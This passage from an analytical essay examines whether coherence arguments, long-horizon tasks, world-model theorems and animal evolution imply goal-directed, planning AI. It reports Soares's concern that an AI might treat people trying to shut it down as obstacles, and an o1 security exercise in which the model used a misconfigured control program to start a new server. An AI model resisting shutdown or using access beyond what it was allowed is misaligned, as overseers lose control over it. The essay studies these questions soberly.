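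However, only an agent that refuses all such trades misses these gains. An agent with a preferential gap may accept or refuse them, so it could adopt the better policy for these offers without ranking food against safety everywhere else. Bales, who is interested only in predicting behaviour, suspects that the money-pump argument for completeness succeeds for that purpose. The safest conclusion is that repeated trade-offs push agents towards a steady rate of exchange, but not necessarily between options they rarely have to compare.

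### The dispute over what the conclusion means

In 2018 Shah disputed the last step, from maximizing expected utility to being goal-directed. He pointed out that any behaviour maximizes some utility function if the function can depend on the whole history of the world. One such function assigns 1 to whatever the system does after each possible history and 0 to every other action. A robot that only twitches therefore maximizes a utility function, but we wouldn't say it was pursuing a goal.

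The same trick can make the victim of a money pump count as consistent. In Bales's example, an agent pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to swap the carrot back for an apple. The agent may have wanted a banana at the first moment, a carrot at the second and an apple at the third. If utilities can depend on time, no sequence of trades shows that an agent is inconsistent, and no prediction follows from the claim that advanced systems will maximize expected utility.

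One response is to let utility depend only on the state of the world at a single moment. Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, argued in 2019 that this excludes ordinary goals. An author might want at least one person to read their book every year for the next thousand years, and no one could tell from the state of the world at a single moment whether that had happened. Letting utility depend on whole histories would include the author's goal, but then the twitching robot would again count as maximizing utility.

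Ronny Fernandez suggested a different limit in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* (2019). He counts a system as goal-directed if treating it as an expected-utility maximizer is the most efficient way to predict it. The twitching robot fails this test, because a far shorter program that prints "twitch" over and over predicts it as well as one that models the world and works out why twitching is best. Fernandez's definition is close to Dennett's definition of having a goal and depends just as much on the observer. Shah replied that many people without technical training predict their laptops best by ascribing goals to them, and that this is no reason to think laptops are dangerous.

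Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, accepts that consistency does not rule out any behaviour, but argues that it can still make some behaviour more likely. The relevant test is whether a system's choices fit the preferences it actually has, rather than preferences an observer could invent to fit them.

Grace imagines an assistant program that buys its owner a gym membership for $5 a week. The program upgrades to a $7 membership with morning classes, then takes a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evening. The owner now pays $6 for a worse membership than the original $5 one. An observer could suppose that the program wanted exactly this sequence. But if it really wants its owner to have gym access and money, and weighs them differently from one decision to the next, it has a reason to change how it weighs them.

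Under this pressure, a system might correct itself, its makers or a selection process might favour more consistent versions, or consistent systems might outcompete the others. Grace expects the resulting system to have similar goals to the original, with less conflict between them. A system that treats a red ball as worth anywhere from 10 to 15 blue balls would probably settle on a figure such as 12, and would be unlikely to start valuing elaborate sequences of trades. It would also pursue its goals more forcefully, just as a driver gets further alone than when swapping seats with someone who wants to go somewhere else.

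Grace leaves open how strong this force is, and observes that humans are still inconsistent after hundreds of thousands of years. The force also cannot act on a system that has no preferences. Shah largely agreed with this version of the argument. He had objected to inferring from a system's intelligence that it has any goals at all, whereas the force Grace describes strengthens weak goals.

Ngo's objection went further. Grace's argument depends on preferences inside the system, but Grace identifies them partly by the outcomes the system's actions tend to favour, so the problem of inferring preferences from behaviour returns. Ngo compared expected utility to health points in a video game. A character dies when its points reach zero, and one could prove theorems about why more points are better. Enough damage also kills real people, but a doctor designing an artificial liver would learn little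 from those theorems. In Ngo's view, nobody yet has a theory of what goals are in a real mind and how they relate to its concepts, instincts and desires, and the mathematics of utility makes this easy to overlook.

Ngo's point limits what the argument can show about mechanisms. It is less damaging to a claim about behaviour under selection, because the score then determines which differences between histories matter.

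### Losses that occur and losses that could occur

An animal that burns energy going in circles tends to leave fewer offspring, even if some utility function ranks going in circles above everything else. Selection therefore provides the kind of limit needed to answer Shah's objection. Two histories can count as the same outcome if the difference between them doesn't affect fitness.

Applying the money-pump argument to natural selection changes the meaning of waste. A money pump takes something the agent values, but selection acts only against losses that lower fitness. The argument therefore works best for things like food, time and energy, which animals want and also need to reproduce.

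Selection also acts only on losses that occur. Suppose that completing a circle of bad trades reduces an animal's expected offspring by 3%, but only one animal in 10,000 ever meets the sequence of offers that completes it. The average loss is 0.0003%. If a brain with consistent preferences needed enough extra energy to reduce expected offspring by 0.01%, selection would favour the inconsistent brain. Selection would favour the consistent brain if every animal met the sequence once in its life, because the average loss from inconsistency would then be 3%.

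A squirrel that prefers seeds to a mate, a mate to its burrow, and its burrow to seeds could therefore do well for generations, because this cycle would hurt it only if it met the three options in the right order and lost something with each swap. Inconsistent trade-offs between food and danger are more likely to matter. Suppose the squirrel forages in the open beside an oak, where it finds 2 seeds a minute, but not beside an equally dangerous wall, where it would find 5. Moving one minute from the oak to the wall would gain it 3 seeds at no extra risk, so it misses out on food every day even if nothing exploits it.

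Even frequent losses may not lead to consistent preferences, because a narrower fix may be easier to evolve. A squirrel that refused to return to any option it had left that morning would stop cycling among the options but keep all three conflicting preferences. Biologists have measured inconsistent choices in real animals, and in some models selection favours such choices.

AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) lists four conditions for an agent to correct its own inconsistency. The agent must be able to detect the inconsistency, the realistic chance of loss must be large enough to make it a priority, the prospect of loss must motivate the agent to become consistent, and the agent must be able to change its own preferences. The self-improving systems Omohundro had in mind, which make their goals explicit, might meet all four. A squirrel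 needs less, because selection can correct its descendants without the squirrel noticing anything, but only if some of them inherit a tendency that avoids the loss.

Bales doubts that the benefits of complete consistency outweigh its disadvantages, even for very capable AI. To exploit a system's inconsistencies, someone would have to know its preferences and control something it wants, and they could often use lies or threats instead, which also work on consistent agents. Removing inconsistencies also takes effort that the system could put into other things, such as understanding financial markets.

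Bales also points to company boards, which face harsh competition and yet often decide by majority vote. Suppose three directors rank plans X, Y and Z in the orders XYZ, YZX and ZXY. Majorities then prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, although each director's ranking is consistent. The squirrel's circle could arise the same way if none of the squirrel's separate systems always prevailed.

In machine learning, training selects only against waste that lowers the training score. A network could keep treating two kinds of task inconsistently if doing so never lowered its score on a training task. Users looking for weaknesses after release might find the inconsistency, and developers could then train against the failures they see. Bales therefore expects optimization to push AI systems towards consistency mainly in the situations they are likely to meet, and most of all where exploitation is a serious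 risk.

Selection against waste favours consistent trade-offs where a system makes them often, where mistakes do a lot of harm and where consistency is easy to achieve. This falls well short of showing that the system will have a single, unified set of goals. *Contra "Strong Coherence"* argues that someone who cares about dogs and diamonds can learn not to waste resources that would bring more of either, and still not apply one utility function in every context.

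## The argument that hard, varied tasks require planning

A system can avoid waste without predicting anything, so the money-pump argument does not settle whether hard, varied tasks require planning. The usual argument for planning is that some long tasks raise problems nobody could have listed in advance, and a system with only stored responses will eventually meet one it has no response for.

### Soares's two claims

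By 2023 language models could write essays and code but did not seem to want anything, and some observers asked when the people who had predicted goal-directed AI would change their minds. Soares (2023) answered in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* that the models were also poor at long tasks, such as large engineering projects or a series of novels full of foreshadowing. He called these two observations "more-or-less the same fact".

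Long projects in the real world keep running into obstacles, and a system that turns to something new each time will not finish one. To finish, it must keep returning to its target, and Soares uses "wanting" to mean only this pattern of behaviour. Nobody would say that an ordinary blender wants to blend apples, but Soares suggests that people might if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in, regardless of what was going on inside it.

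Soares's second claim, for which he admits he gives even less argument, is that an AI may not want what it was trained to pursue. Evolution gave humans separate wants that usually led to descendants, and he expects training for X to similarly give an AI a tangle of wants that merely went along with X during training. If only the first claim were true, developers would get persistent systems that pursue what the developers chose. Soares's worry depends on both claims, because a system that is good at removing obstacles and has the wrong target would treat people who try to shut it down as another obstacle.

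Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar case, mostly about tenacity, in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and its online supplement. They concede that many people give up at the first setback, but they credit humanity's progress on large scientific and engineering problems to tenacious individuals and institutions. They doubt that a machine could match that progress without some tenacity, though it would not need to feel determined, just as the chess computer Deep Blue played without any passion for chess.

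Their example is o1, a model that OpenAI had trained to solve puzzles in general. In a 2024 security exercise, o1 had to break into a server and retrieve a secret text, but the server had failed to start. The model found a badly configured control program on the testers' network and used it to start a new copy of the server with an instruction to print the text. OpenAI had not trained o1 to be a hacker, so the incident fits the first claim. It doesn't support the second, because o1 was trying to retrieve the text that the testers had told it to find.

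Wanting in Soares's sense is close to the end-state definition of goal-directedness. The body meets that definition by regulating its water content, which it does without predicting anything. To show that hard, varied tasks require planning, Soares therefore also needs the premise that real obstacles are too varied for stored responses to cover. He thinks long tasks probably require skill at working out what the world is like and how to get around in it, but he does not argue for this in detail.

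### Objections to Soares's argument

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, made the main objection in the discussion of Soares's post. A model that is good at answering "Which action would best achieve X?" may be just as good at answering the same question about Y. Its suggestions adapt to obstacles in both cases, so on Soares's definition it wants whichever goal is in the latest question, and its users can change what it wants by asking a different question. Arguments that AI is dangerous depend on a system whose wants people cannot easily control or test. Christiano accused Soares of switching from one meaning of "want" to the other.

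A defender quoted a reply Soares had given elsewhere, which argued that the world is too unpredictable for anyone to write out a full plan in advance. A biologist who tried would need a branch for every possible result of every experiment, and would have to work out what to conclude from results that never occur. For the same reason, a chess program can't list all its moves before the game begins. The planner has to keep running as results come in, so a model that only answers questions has to become part of something that acts.

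Other readers saw no difficulty in this, since a user can ask again after each new result. One reader imagined a six-month project in which a person rates each hour of the model's work by how well it seems to serve the project. Training might then produce a model that aims for a good rating each hour but has no six-month goal. The combination of model, memory and repeated questions would still steer towards completing the project. That combination would meet Soares's definition even if the model alone did not.

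Chess programs are a simpler example of the problem. Soares accepts that a chess program wants checkmate in a limited sense, because it steers towards checkmate whatever its opponent does. But as one reader pointed out, it does nothing to stop an opponent from tipping over the board. The program plans many moves ahead, but only within the game.

A later review of the post adds that a system could want both to finish a long project and to act with integrity, and could put integrity first when the two conflict. Persistence at long tasks is therefore compatible with several motives, so it gives the unity claim little support.

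Soares calls his argument almost tautological, and it is if wanting is defined purely by behaviour, because reaching distant targets despite obstacles then counts as both the ability and the wanting. One reader asked for predictions that would distinguish the theory from its rivals, and offered an opposing prediction that AI systems would manage long tasks, such as writing books with foreshadowing, without becoming goal-directed across situations. A claim about mechanisms also needs a reason why stored responses would eventually not be enough.

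### Search as a way to save space

In their 2019 paper on learned optimizers, Hubinger and colleagues gave two reasons why training might produce systems that search for good actions. The first is that training methods tend to favour simple networks, so when a task requires a very complicated set of responses, training will tend to find a compressed version of them. One way to compress them is to store what the situations have in common, such as how the environment works, together with a procedure that searches for a good action when the system needs one. The second is that tuning a separate response for each situation takes more optimization with every new situation, whereas a search procedure, once training has found it, works in all of them.

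Suppose a robot works in a building with 1,000 locations, has 4 possible actions at each, and may have to reach any of 50 targets. A table that gives the right action for every combination of location and target has 1,000 × 50 = 50,000 entries. A map that lists where each action leads from each location has 1,000 × 4 = 4,000 entries, however many targets there are. But the map does not give the right action, so the robot has to search for it before acting, for example by tracing routes outwards from its location until one reaches the target. This can mean checking up to 4,000 moves.

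The saving is smaller than it appears from these figures, because each map entry takes more space than each table entry. A table entry specifies one of 4 actions, which takes 2 bits, while a map entry specifies one of 1,000 locations, which takes about 10. The table therefore takes 100,000 bits and the map about 40,000, plus the space for the search procedure. With fewer than 20 targets, the table would be smaller.

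The map has a clearer advantage when something unexpected happens. If someone locks a door, the robot corrects one or two entries in its map and searches again. In the table, every entry whose route went through that door is now wrong, and nothing in the table shows which entries those are. The missing step in Soares's argument is that a system with a map can deal with an obstacle that its training never included, as long as it notices the obstacle.

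Hubinger and colleagues expect training to find a search procedure only if the tasks are too varied for stored responses to be practical, the network has the capacity to hold such a procedure, and training can reach one through small changes to the weights. A bias towards simple networks helps. Memory that lasts from one step to the next may also help, as may tasks that involve predicting people, since people plan. Penalizing a network for the time it takes to answer makes search less likely, because search is slow. Planning also takes time and energy in animals. If developers build a search into the system by hand, there is less benefit in the network learning another.

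The robot could also follow a simple rule instead of using a table or a search. If the 1,000 locations form an open grid of 40 by 25, it can move along one axis until it is level with its target, then along the other. This rule gives a right action for all 50,000 combinations, including any that training never covered, without a table or a map. Neural networks often generalize by learning regularities of this kind. The rule would fail if there were walls in the way, but a slightly longer one might cope with most walls. The compression argument is therefore strong against plain memorization, but it favours search only where no simpler rule covers the situations that matter.

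### A theorem about world models

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved part of this argument in *General agents contain world models*. They showed that any system able to achieve a wide enough range of goals must contain the information in a model of its environment, whatever its design or training. They also point out that the good regulator theorem of 1970, often cited for a similar result, proves only that, under strong assumptions, a good controller always responds to the same state in the same way. Even a machine that did the same thing in every state would meet this condition.

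The new theorem assumes an environment with a finite number of states, where the agent always has at least two available actions. The agent can see which state it is in and can eventually get from any state to any other. Taking a given action in a given state leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability, P. A world model here means an estimate of each of these probabilities, written P̂, with a known limit on its error.

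A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, each of which requires the agent to reach certain states or take certain actions now, at the next moment or eventually. The number of sub-goals is the goal's depth, n. Goals can also offer alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot might succeed either by repairing a machine through a fixed series of operations or by finding an engineer and raising the alarm.

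The agent need not be perfect. Its failure rate, δ, limits how far it can fall short of the best possible agent on any goal of depth n or less:

chance of success ≥ (1 − δ) × best possible chance of success

If the best possible agent would either repair the machine or alert the engineer 60% of the time, an agent with δ = 0.2 must succeed at least 48% of the time. Richens and colleagues proved that if an agent meets this standard for some depth n greater than 1, its choices determine an estimate of every transition probability, with an error of

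|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) ÷ ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

If an action works half the time (P = 0.5) and an agent with δ = 0.2 can handle goals with a depth of 51, the error is at most √(0.5 ÷ (50 × 0.8)), or about 0.11. At a depth of 5,001 it is at most about 0.011, so reducing the bound tenfold takes about a hundred times the depth. Even an agent with δ = 0.9 has an error of at most 0.032 at that depth.

For rare outcomes, the limit on the error can be larger than the probability being estimated. With P = 0.01, δ = 0.2 and a depth of 51, the limit is 0.022, more than twice the probability. A competent agent may therefore contain very little information about such outcomes.

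### How choices reveal the estimates

The proof relies on giving the agent choices and observing what it picks. For example, a robot might face a sticky door that opens on 30% of pushes and then shuts itself. An experimenter tells the robot to push the door 20 times and lets it aim for one of two outcomes, that the door opens at most r times or that it opens more than r times. The robot must commit to one outcome with its first action, such as by pressing a left or right button. Because it cannot influence how often the door opens, its best choice is the more likely outcome.

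With r = 5, the chance of at most 5 openings is 42%, so the robot should bet on more than 5. With r = 6, the chance of at most 6 openings is 61%, so it should bet on at most 6. An experimenter who raises r from 0 will see a perfect robot switch at 6, which gives an estimate of 6 ÷ 20 = 0.3. A less reliable robot may choose wrongly when the alternatives are close. With δ = 0.4, it could switch anywhere from 5 to 7, so the estimate could be between 0.25 and 0.35. More pushes would narrow that range.

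The result does not apply to agents that look only one step ahead. Richens and colleagues proved that if every goal must be achieved at the next step, even a perfect agent's choices cannot be used to estimate any transition probability with a useful bound on the error. Such an agent only has to know which action is most likely to work. It would choose the same action whether that action worked 90% of the time or 30%, as long as the others worked less often.

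Richens and colleagues also tested a simplified version of the method on trained agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Agents trained on longer records of random exploration could handle deeper goals, and the method recovered more accurate models from them. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply, but the average error in the recovered models still shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n.

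Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extended the theorem to agents that act partly at random. These agents must have a failure rate below one half, because an agent that picks between the two alternatives by tossing a coin always achieves at least half of the best possible chance, and its choices reveal nothing. Cifuentes also showed that simpler goals are enough, such as having the door open several times in a row or else stay shut several times in a row. Cifuentes counts two sub-goals for every push and one for the opening commitment, so 20 pushes make a depth of 41. On that count, the depths in the worked figures would roughly double.

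The theorem also holds when the agent cannot fully observe its state, even if all states look identical to it. This is possible because the test goals refer to the true states, and a robot that wanders at random will eventually push the door often enough without knowing it. The agent needs skill only for its first choice, between the two alternatives. Cifuentes notes that the agent would not need to know the true probabilities if the goals referred only to what it can observe, and that the result might also fail if slow success counted for less.

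### Knowledge without search

The robot at the door has to know the odds, but it does not have to search for a route or compare plans. Richens and colleagues prove that the agent's choices encode a world model, but leave open whether the agent uses that model to plan. A table that held the right action for every history and every goal would satisfy the theorem. An experimenter could recover the whole model from the table by asking enough questions about doors, even though using the table involves no search.

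The theorem also does not show that the agent has goals of its own. The experimenter supplies every goal, as with the network that fetches whichever block an instruction names, and the proof relies on the agent switching between these goals. The result supports the premise that long, varied tasks require knowledge of how the world works, but it does not support Soares's claim about what a system will end up wanting, and it is irrelevant to the unity claim.

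Ordinary tasks may require much less knowledge than the theorem's goals do. The theorem assumes competence at every goal up to depth n, and although the proof needs only a small set of them, these are bets on how often an action will have a certain result. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, find this class of goals unnatural. They asked instead how much the best fixed set of responses for a single reward reveals about an environment when the observer starts with no idea how that environment works. The answer is

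number of states × log₂(number of actions) bits

The part of the robot's table that deals with one target lists one of 4 actions for each of the building's 1,000 locations, which takes 2,000 bits. If actions can have uncertain results, a complete description of the building takes almost four million probabilities. An agent can therefore be perfect at one task while its behaviour encodes only a tiny part of a world model.

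Richens and colleagues suggest that animals could have acquired world models from having to solve simple navigation tasks at the first attempt, perhaps because failure meant death. This pressure is plausible, but natural selection acts only on how well an animal meets the goals that its way of life presents, and those goals need not require it to know what every action does in every state.

### Brooks and the world as its own model

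The theorem is partly a reply to the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who argued in *Intelligence without Representation* (1991) that the world is its own best model. Brooks thought that a robot needs no internal description of its surroundings because it can look at them, and that loops connecting sensing directly to action can produce all intelligent behaviour. Richens and colleagues grant that systems trained without an explicit model have since learned to handle a wide range of tasks, which seemed to support his view. But they conclude that no system can become general without learning how the world works.

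In the door test, the robot must commit to a course of action before its first push, when it has nothing yet to see, so observation is not enough. An agent that has to choose early between two long courses of action needs some idea of how each will turn out. Many everyday tasks don't require such an early commitment. A robot that can try a door, see that it is stuck and turn to another can do well without knowing how often doors stick.

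Brooks's position is also easier to defend as a claim about mechanisms than as a claim about information. A collection of sensing-and-acting loops that passed all the door tests would contain a world model in the theorem's sense, but it might have no separate part that represented the building and nothing that searched for routes. Harwood and colleagues likewise point out that Brooks's argument against models designed by engineers does not rule out that successful systems rely on implicit ones.

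## When drives and heuristics beat planning

Many animals, like Brooks's robots, do well by reacting to what they sense. Biologists and philosophers have tried to explain why selection so often produces only such mechanisms, and when it should produce a planner.

### Executing adaptations

An animal's behaviour comes from mechanisms, or adaptations, that natural selection built in past environments because they raised fitness there. Tooby and Cosmides (1990) argue in *The Past Explains the Present* that treating the animal as trying to raise its fitness confuses selection with the mechanisms it produced. The animal's behaviour helps it reproduce only to the extent that the present resembles the past in the ways that matter to those mechanisms.

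The essay *Adaptation Executors* uses human taste as an example. If taste adjusted to promote fitness, people who ate too many calories and too few micronutrients would start to find lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers unpleasant. This doesn't happen, because taste evolved when calories were scarcer than micronutrients.

The biologist Robin Dunbar suggested in 1988 that the many social strategies within a species could all express one rule, such as "Maximize the number of offspring you rear to maturity". An animal that followed this rule in everything it did would satisfy the unity claim. Tooby and Cosmides reject this view. They accept that some psychological mechanisms seek goals, by regulating behaviour until the world matches a state the animal represents internally. But although selection tends to raise fitness, that does not make fitness the goal of any of these mechanisms.

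Their argument leaves open whether selection produces planners, because an adaptation can itself be a planner. A chess program, for example, only executes instructions, but some of those instructions compare moves by their consequences. Still, anyone who expects selection to produce planners has to explain why a simpler mechanism would not work as well.

### Drives and preferences

The philosopher Kim Sterelny addressed this question in *Thought in a Hostile World* (2003). Spurrett explains the theory in detail before criticizing it in *The Natural History of Desire* (2015).

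The theory starts with a mechanism that connects one cue to one response. Hair cells on a cockroach's head register a gust of air, and the cockroach runs. This mechanism requires few resources, and it works because such gusts often come from a striking predator. Sterelny calls an environment transparent when simple cues reliably indicate what matters to the animal. In a translucent environment, the same cue can indicate several things. In a hostile one, other organisms produce misleading cues. Some predators, for example, copy the flashes that fireflies use to find mates, and eat the fireflies that approach.

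Animals can cope with unreliable cues by combining several. Cuckoos lay their eggs in reed warblers' nests, and a warbler decides whether to reject an egg based on its size, colour, shape and time of appearance, and on whether a cuckoo has been nearby. Animals can also respond to the same fact in several ways. An animal that notices a predator might flee, approach it or stay alert. When an animal can both combine cues and choose among several responses, Sterelny thinks it has something like beliefs, meaning information about the world that can guide many different actions.

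Sterelny does not think the same argument works for motivation. The parts of an animal do not benefit from deceiving each other, as a cuckoo benefits from deceiving a warbler. Selection should therefore make internal signals such as hunger and thirst reliable, and the animal can act on these drives directly. If two drives conflict, a built-in order of priority can settle the conflict. Sterelny asks what an animal would gain from preferences about drinks when thirst already sends it to water.

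Sterelny defines a preference as a represented goal that an animal can reason towards. He argues that preferences are useful when an animal has many actions to choose from, when its needs change or new ones arise, and when it does better to balance its motives than to act on the strongest. Preferences also allow it to act without an immediate emotional reward. Sterelny thinks that hominids, the group that includes humans, have such preferences, and that a few other species perhaps do too. Even in humans, he expects quicker and cruder mechanisms to control much of behaviour.

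In *Friendly Thoughts on the Evolution of Cognition*, Papineau (2004) doubts that the boundary between drives and preferences is so sharp. The male sex drive has a target in the outside world, fertilizing eggs, as well as an effect on hormone levels. Simple associative learning can also create new wants. An animal that regularly passes a landmark on its way to food comes to value reaching the landmark, and will learn other behaviour to reach it even when no food follows.

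Internal signals are also less reliable than Sterelny supposes. Spurrett (2018), in *The Descent of Preferences*, notes that artificial sweeteners activate the receptors for digestible sugar. Temperature receptors are also unevenly distributed. Cold receptors outnumber warm receptors by about eight to one on the human nose and four to one on the cheeks, while the lips have almost no cold receptors. The brain has to combine these signals before it can determine whether the body needs warmth.

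### Goals instead of stored rules

The philosopher Armin Schulz argued in *The benefits of rule following* (2013) that Sterelny had not explained clearly enough how the benefits of drives and desires compare. Schulz instead proposed a biological version of the compression argument, in which an organism with an explicit rule about what it ought to do does not need to memorize a separate response for every state of the world.

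In *The Evolution of Representational Decision Making*, Schulz illustrates this with an ape invited to join a coalition. A purely reflexive ape would need one stored response for a hand gesture from five higher-ranking apes, another for an eye movement from the same five, and more for offers from seven lower-ranking apes. An ape that first classified all of these as offers from an attractive coalition could use a single response. An ape with an explicit goal could compute its response from a few facts, such as the coalition's size and its own rank, instead of relying on stored responses.

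On this account, representing goals mainly lets an animal do the same things more efficiently. But it is slower than a reflex and takes more attention, so Schulz expects it to benefit the animal only when the right response depends on more than a few cues, the animal can compute that response fairly easily, and the environment changes fairly often.

A reviewer of Schulz's book *Efficient Cognition* doubted that the resources used by reflexes and by representations can be compared. In one of the book's examples, representing the environment reduces an organism's stored responses from 16 to 8. But a reflexive animal does not look up its responses in a table. Its reflexes use energy, and Schulz gives no way to weigh that energy against the resources needed to store and process representations. An animal's body may also solve a problem that seems to require computation. A female cricket can find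 a chirping male without representing where he is, because the placement of her hearing organs produces sound patterns that steer her towards him.

Schulz's conclusion also does not establish the planning claim. An ape could compute its response from the coalition's size and its own rank without predicting what would happen if it joined. Schulz's argument favours planning only where the most efficient computation compares outcomes.

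### Preferences without planning

Spurrett uses "preference" to mean an internal value attached to an action or a state of the world. A preference is simpler than a goal and need not be conscious. Preferences help an animal choose actions efficiently. Foraging in one place may bring food but use up water and time and put the animal in danger, and the animal cannot use its legs to forage and flee at the same time.

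A fixed priority sometimes avoids the need to compare values. Sea slugs would eat their own eggs, but while laying them they release a hormone that suppresses eating, so they don't have to assign the eggs a low value as food. But a rigid order of priorities can be wasteful, as Spurrett points out. If any amount of food outranked any amount of water, an animal would pass up a long drink for a crumb.

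To make such trade-offs, an animal needs to value food, water and safety on a common scale. Spurrett expects selection to favour this when the animal can use its body in several competing ways, when simple cues are not enough to guide its behaviour, when the benefits outweigh the drawbacks, and when evolution can reach the design. Without the last two conditions, the argument would imply that organisms represent the expected utility of their options completely and consistently, but Spurrett observes that "none of them do".

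Spurrett gives several reasons for this. Nerve cells save capacity by registering values relative to a shifting baseline, so the value an animal places on an option can depend on the other options present. Animals also save effort by grouping their options. An omnivore might rank foods in detail but switch from foraging to fleeing whenever danger passes some threshold, without comparing every food with every escape route. The brain evaluates options in several places at once, and these evaluations can conflict.

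In *The Priority of Preferences in the Evolution of Minds*, Spurrett argues that preferences could have evolved before anything like beliefs. The main evidence is that some reinforcement-learning systems, such as the Atari-playing DQN, learn to choose well without a model of how their environment works. Spurrett warns that designers often help such systems, for example by giving a chess-learning program the position of every piece so that it doesn't have to recognize the pieces by sight.

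Pressure for efficient trade-offs can therefore produce preferences without planning. This gives the unity claim some support, because a common scale makes consistent choices easier. But an animal that ranks foods carefully and flees at a fixed threshold would choose consistently among foods without trading food for safety at a steady rate.

### When planning is worth its cost

The conditions that favour each design follow from a simple comparison. Suppose an animal is competing for a prize worth V. A cue-follower picks the right action with probability r, and a planner with probability s. Planning also costs C in energy and lost time. Their average gains are

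cue-follower: rV

planner: sV − C

The planner does better when its extra accuracy, s − r, multiplied by the value of the prize, V, is greater than the cost of planning, C.

Suppose a prize is worth 10 units. A cue-follower that is right 90% of the time gains 9 units on average. A planner that is right 98% of the time gains 9.8, but planning uses up 1.5 units, which leaves 8.3. The cue-follower does better even though it makes five times as many mistakes. If the cue is right only 60% of the time, the cue-follower gains 6 units and the planner does better. The two do equally well when the cue is right 83% of the time. Larger prizes also favor the planner. With a prize of 20 units and a cue that is right 90% of the time, the planner gains 18.1 units and the cue-follower gains 18.

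Delay can make planning worse than following a cue, especially when there is very little time to act, as when an insect escapes a toad's tongue. Suppose the cue is right only 60% of the time, but a quarter of the prizes disappear while the planner is thinking. The planner's average gain falls to 0.75 × 9.8 − 1.5 = 5.85, slightly less than the cue-follower's 6.

A variable environment favours planning if conditions change faster than the animal can learn new cues. If the new conditions last, the animal can form a new habit and stop planning. Variability also makes it useful to be able to both follow cues and plan. If the cue is 90% reliable on half of all occasions and 60% on the rest, the cue-follower averages 7.5 and the planner 8.3. An animal that could tell the occasions apart without extra effort, and planned only when the cue was poor, would average 8.65.

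Having more actions to choose from increases both the number of responses a reflexive animal must store and the number of futures a planner could examine. With 4 possible actions at each step, there are 4,096 sequences of six steps. With 8 actions, there are 262,144. Even with only 4 actions, there are more than 268 million sequences of 14 steps.

No animal could check every possible plan, so a planner has to decide when to stop. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023) describes a proposal that the brain starts with a stored policy, a rule for what to do in each state, and improves it by planning until further improvement is no longer worth the time.

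### Simulated predators and prey

In *Spatial planning with long visual range benefits escape from visual predators*, Mugan and MacIver (2020) simulated a chase to test where planning helps. The prey had to cross a 15-by-15 grid to reach safety. The predator moved about 1.5 times as fast as the prey, heading toward it 75% of the time and moving at random otherwise.

The planning prey had a complete map and an accurate model of the predator's behaviour. Before each move it could simulate up to 5,000 future states, enough to look about six moves ahead, but reaching safety took at least 14. The habit-based prey chose a whole route that had previously brought a planning prey to safety. It favoured routes that had worked well in earlier trials, and it never changed course during a chase.

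Mugan and MacIver represented open water as an empty grid and limited the prey's sight to between one and five squares. Simulating more states improved survival, mainly when the prey could see further. But stored routes worked about as well as full planning at every visual range. The successful routes were simple, similar to one another, and tended to follow the edge of the grid.

In Mugan and MacIver's simulations of land, prey could see any distance unless an obstacle blocked their view. The researchers generated 200 layouts, 20 at each of ten levels of clutter, and planning beat habit significantly only at the middle levels. Nearly open and very cluttered layouts had standard escape routes. The middle ones were patchy, with open and enclosed areas side by side as in a savanna, and the best route depended on what the predator did. Prey that planned hid behind obstacles and used them to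 divert the predator. When the researchers restricted the prey's sight in the patchiest of these layouts, planning did no better than habit had done with unrestricted sight.

Mugan and MacIver then matched the layouts to natural habitats by the pattern of gaps between obstacles. Planning had a clear advantage in layouts that resembled land habitats, but no statistically significant advantage in those that resembled either coral reefs and other cluttered underwater habitats or coastal waters with small patches of seagrass. Visual range increased about a hundredfold when vertebrates moved onto land, and the researchers suggest that this, together with patchy terrain, helped planning to evolve.

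A third kind of prey followed habits in poorly connected parts of the grid and planned when it entered well-connected ones. In patchy layouts, its survival rate did not differ significantly from that of prey that planned every move. It would have a clear advantage if planning required a lot of resources.

The simulations favored planning. The predator did not move while the prey was thinking, so the prey lost no time by planning. The habit-based prey also could not react to the predator during the chase. A rule such as "keep an obstacle between yourself and the predator" would have been a harder test. The results show that planning beats fixed routes in patchy habitats, but they leave open whether it also beats good heuristics there.

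Planning might take less computation than these simulations imply. *Achieving mouse-level strategic evasion performance using real-time computational planning* (Espinosa, Wink and colleagues, 2022) describes a planning program that evaded a robot predator as well as live mice did, using orders of magnitude less computation than a widely used planning method. A planner that uses little computation can therefore do the task, although the mice may do it some other way.

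### Evolution without a set objective

In *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments*, Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues (2025) at Harvard's Kempner Institute let simulated agents evolve without a task, in worlds with populations of more than 60,000. Each agent had a small neural network with roughly 10,000 to 25,000 weights. Agents needed food and water to survive, and those that gathered enough could copy themselves with random changes to the weights. John (2026) explains in the institute's own account, *What Happens When AI Isn’t Trained, But Evolves?*, that the agents had no learning signal and changed only through mutation. This was still strong optimization, because the variants that reproduced most spread through the population.

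On a map with a beach, early agents wandered out of the water and died, so food piled up on land. Some populations whose agents had a compass then evolved the ability to walk inland, eat and return to the water. This happened in every run on grids at least 256 squares wide. In a separate experiment in open water, agents that could see nearby squares spent less time moving and more time eating than blind agents. The sighted agents attacked other agents fairly rarely, but about 75% of their attacks succeeded.

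This behaviour was adaptive, but there is no evidence that planning emerged. Bejjani and colleagues do not report testing for it, and their design makes it unlikely. The networks had no memory, so an agent could not remember a plan from one step to the next. Each agent could sense its own food and water levels, its direction and the resources on its square. A rule such as "head inland when full of water and turn back when it runs low" could produce the long trips.

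Differences between the maps also suggest that the agents relied on simple rules. Populations with a compass adapted more easily to an island or an isthmus than to land around a lake or channel, where they occasionally died out. Bejjani and colleagues suspect that this is because walking straight east or west always leads back to water on an island or isthmus, while no rule that easy works on the other maps. The experiment shows what selection can achieve with small reactive networks, but it provides little evidence about what would evolve in networks with memory and enough capacity to run a search.

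### Novel tasks

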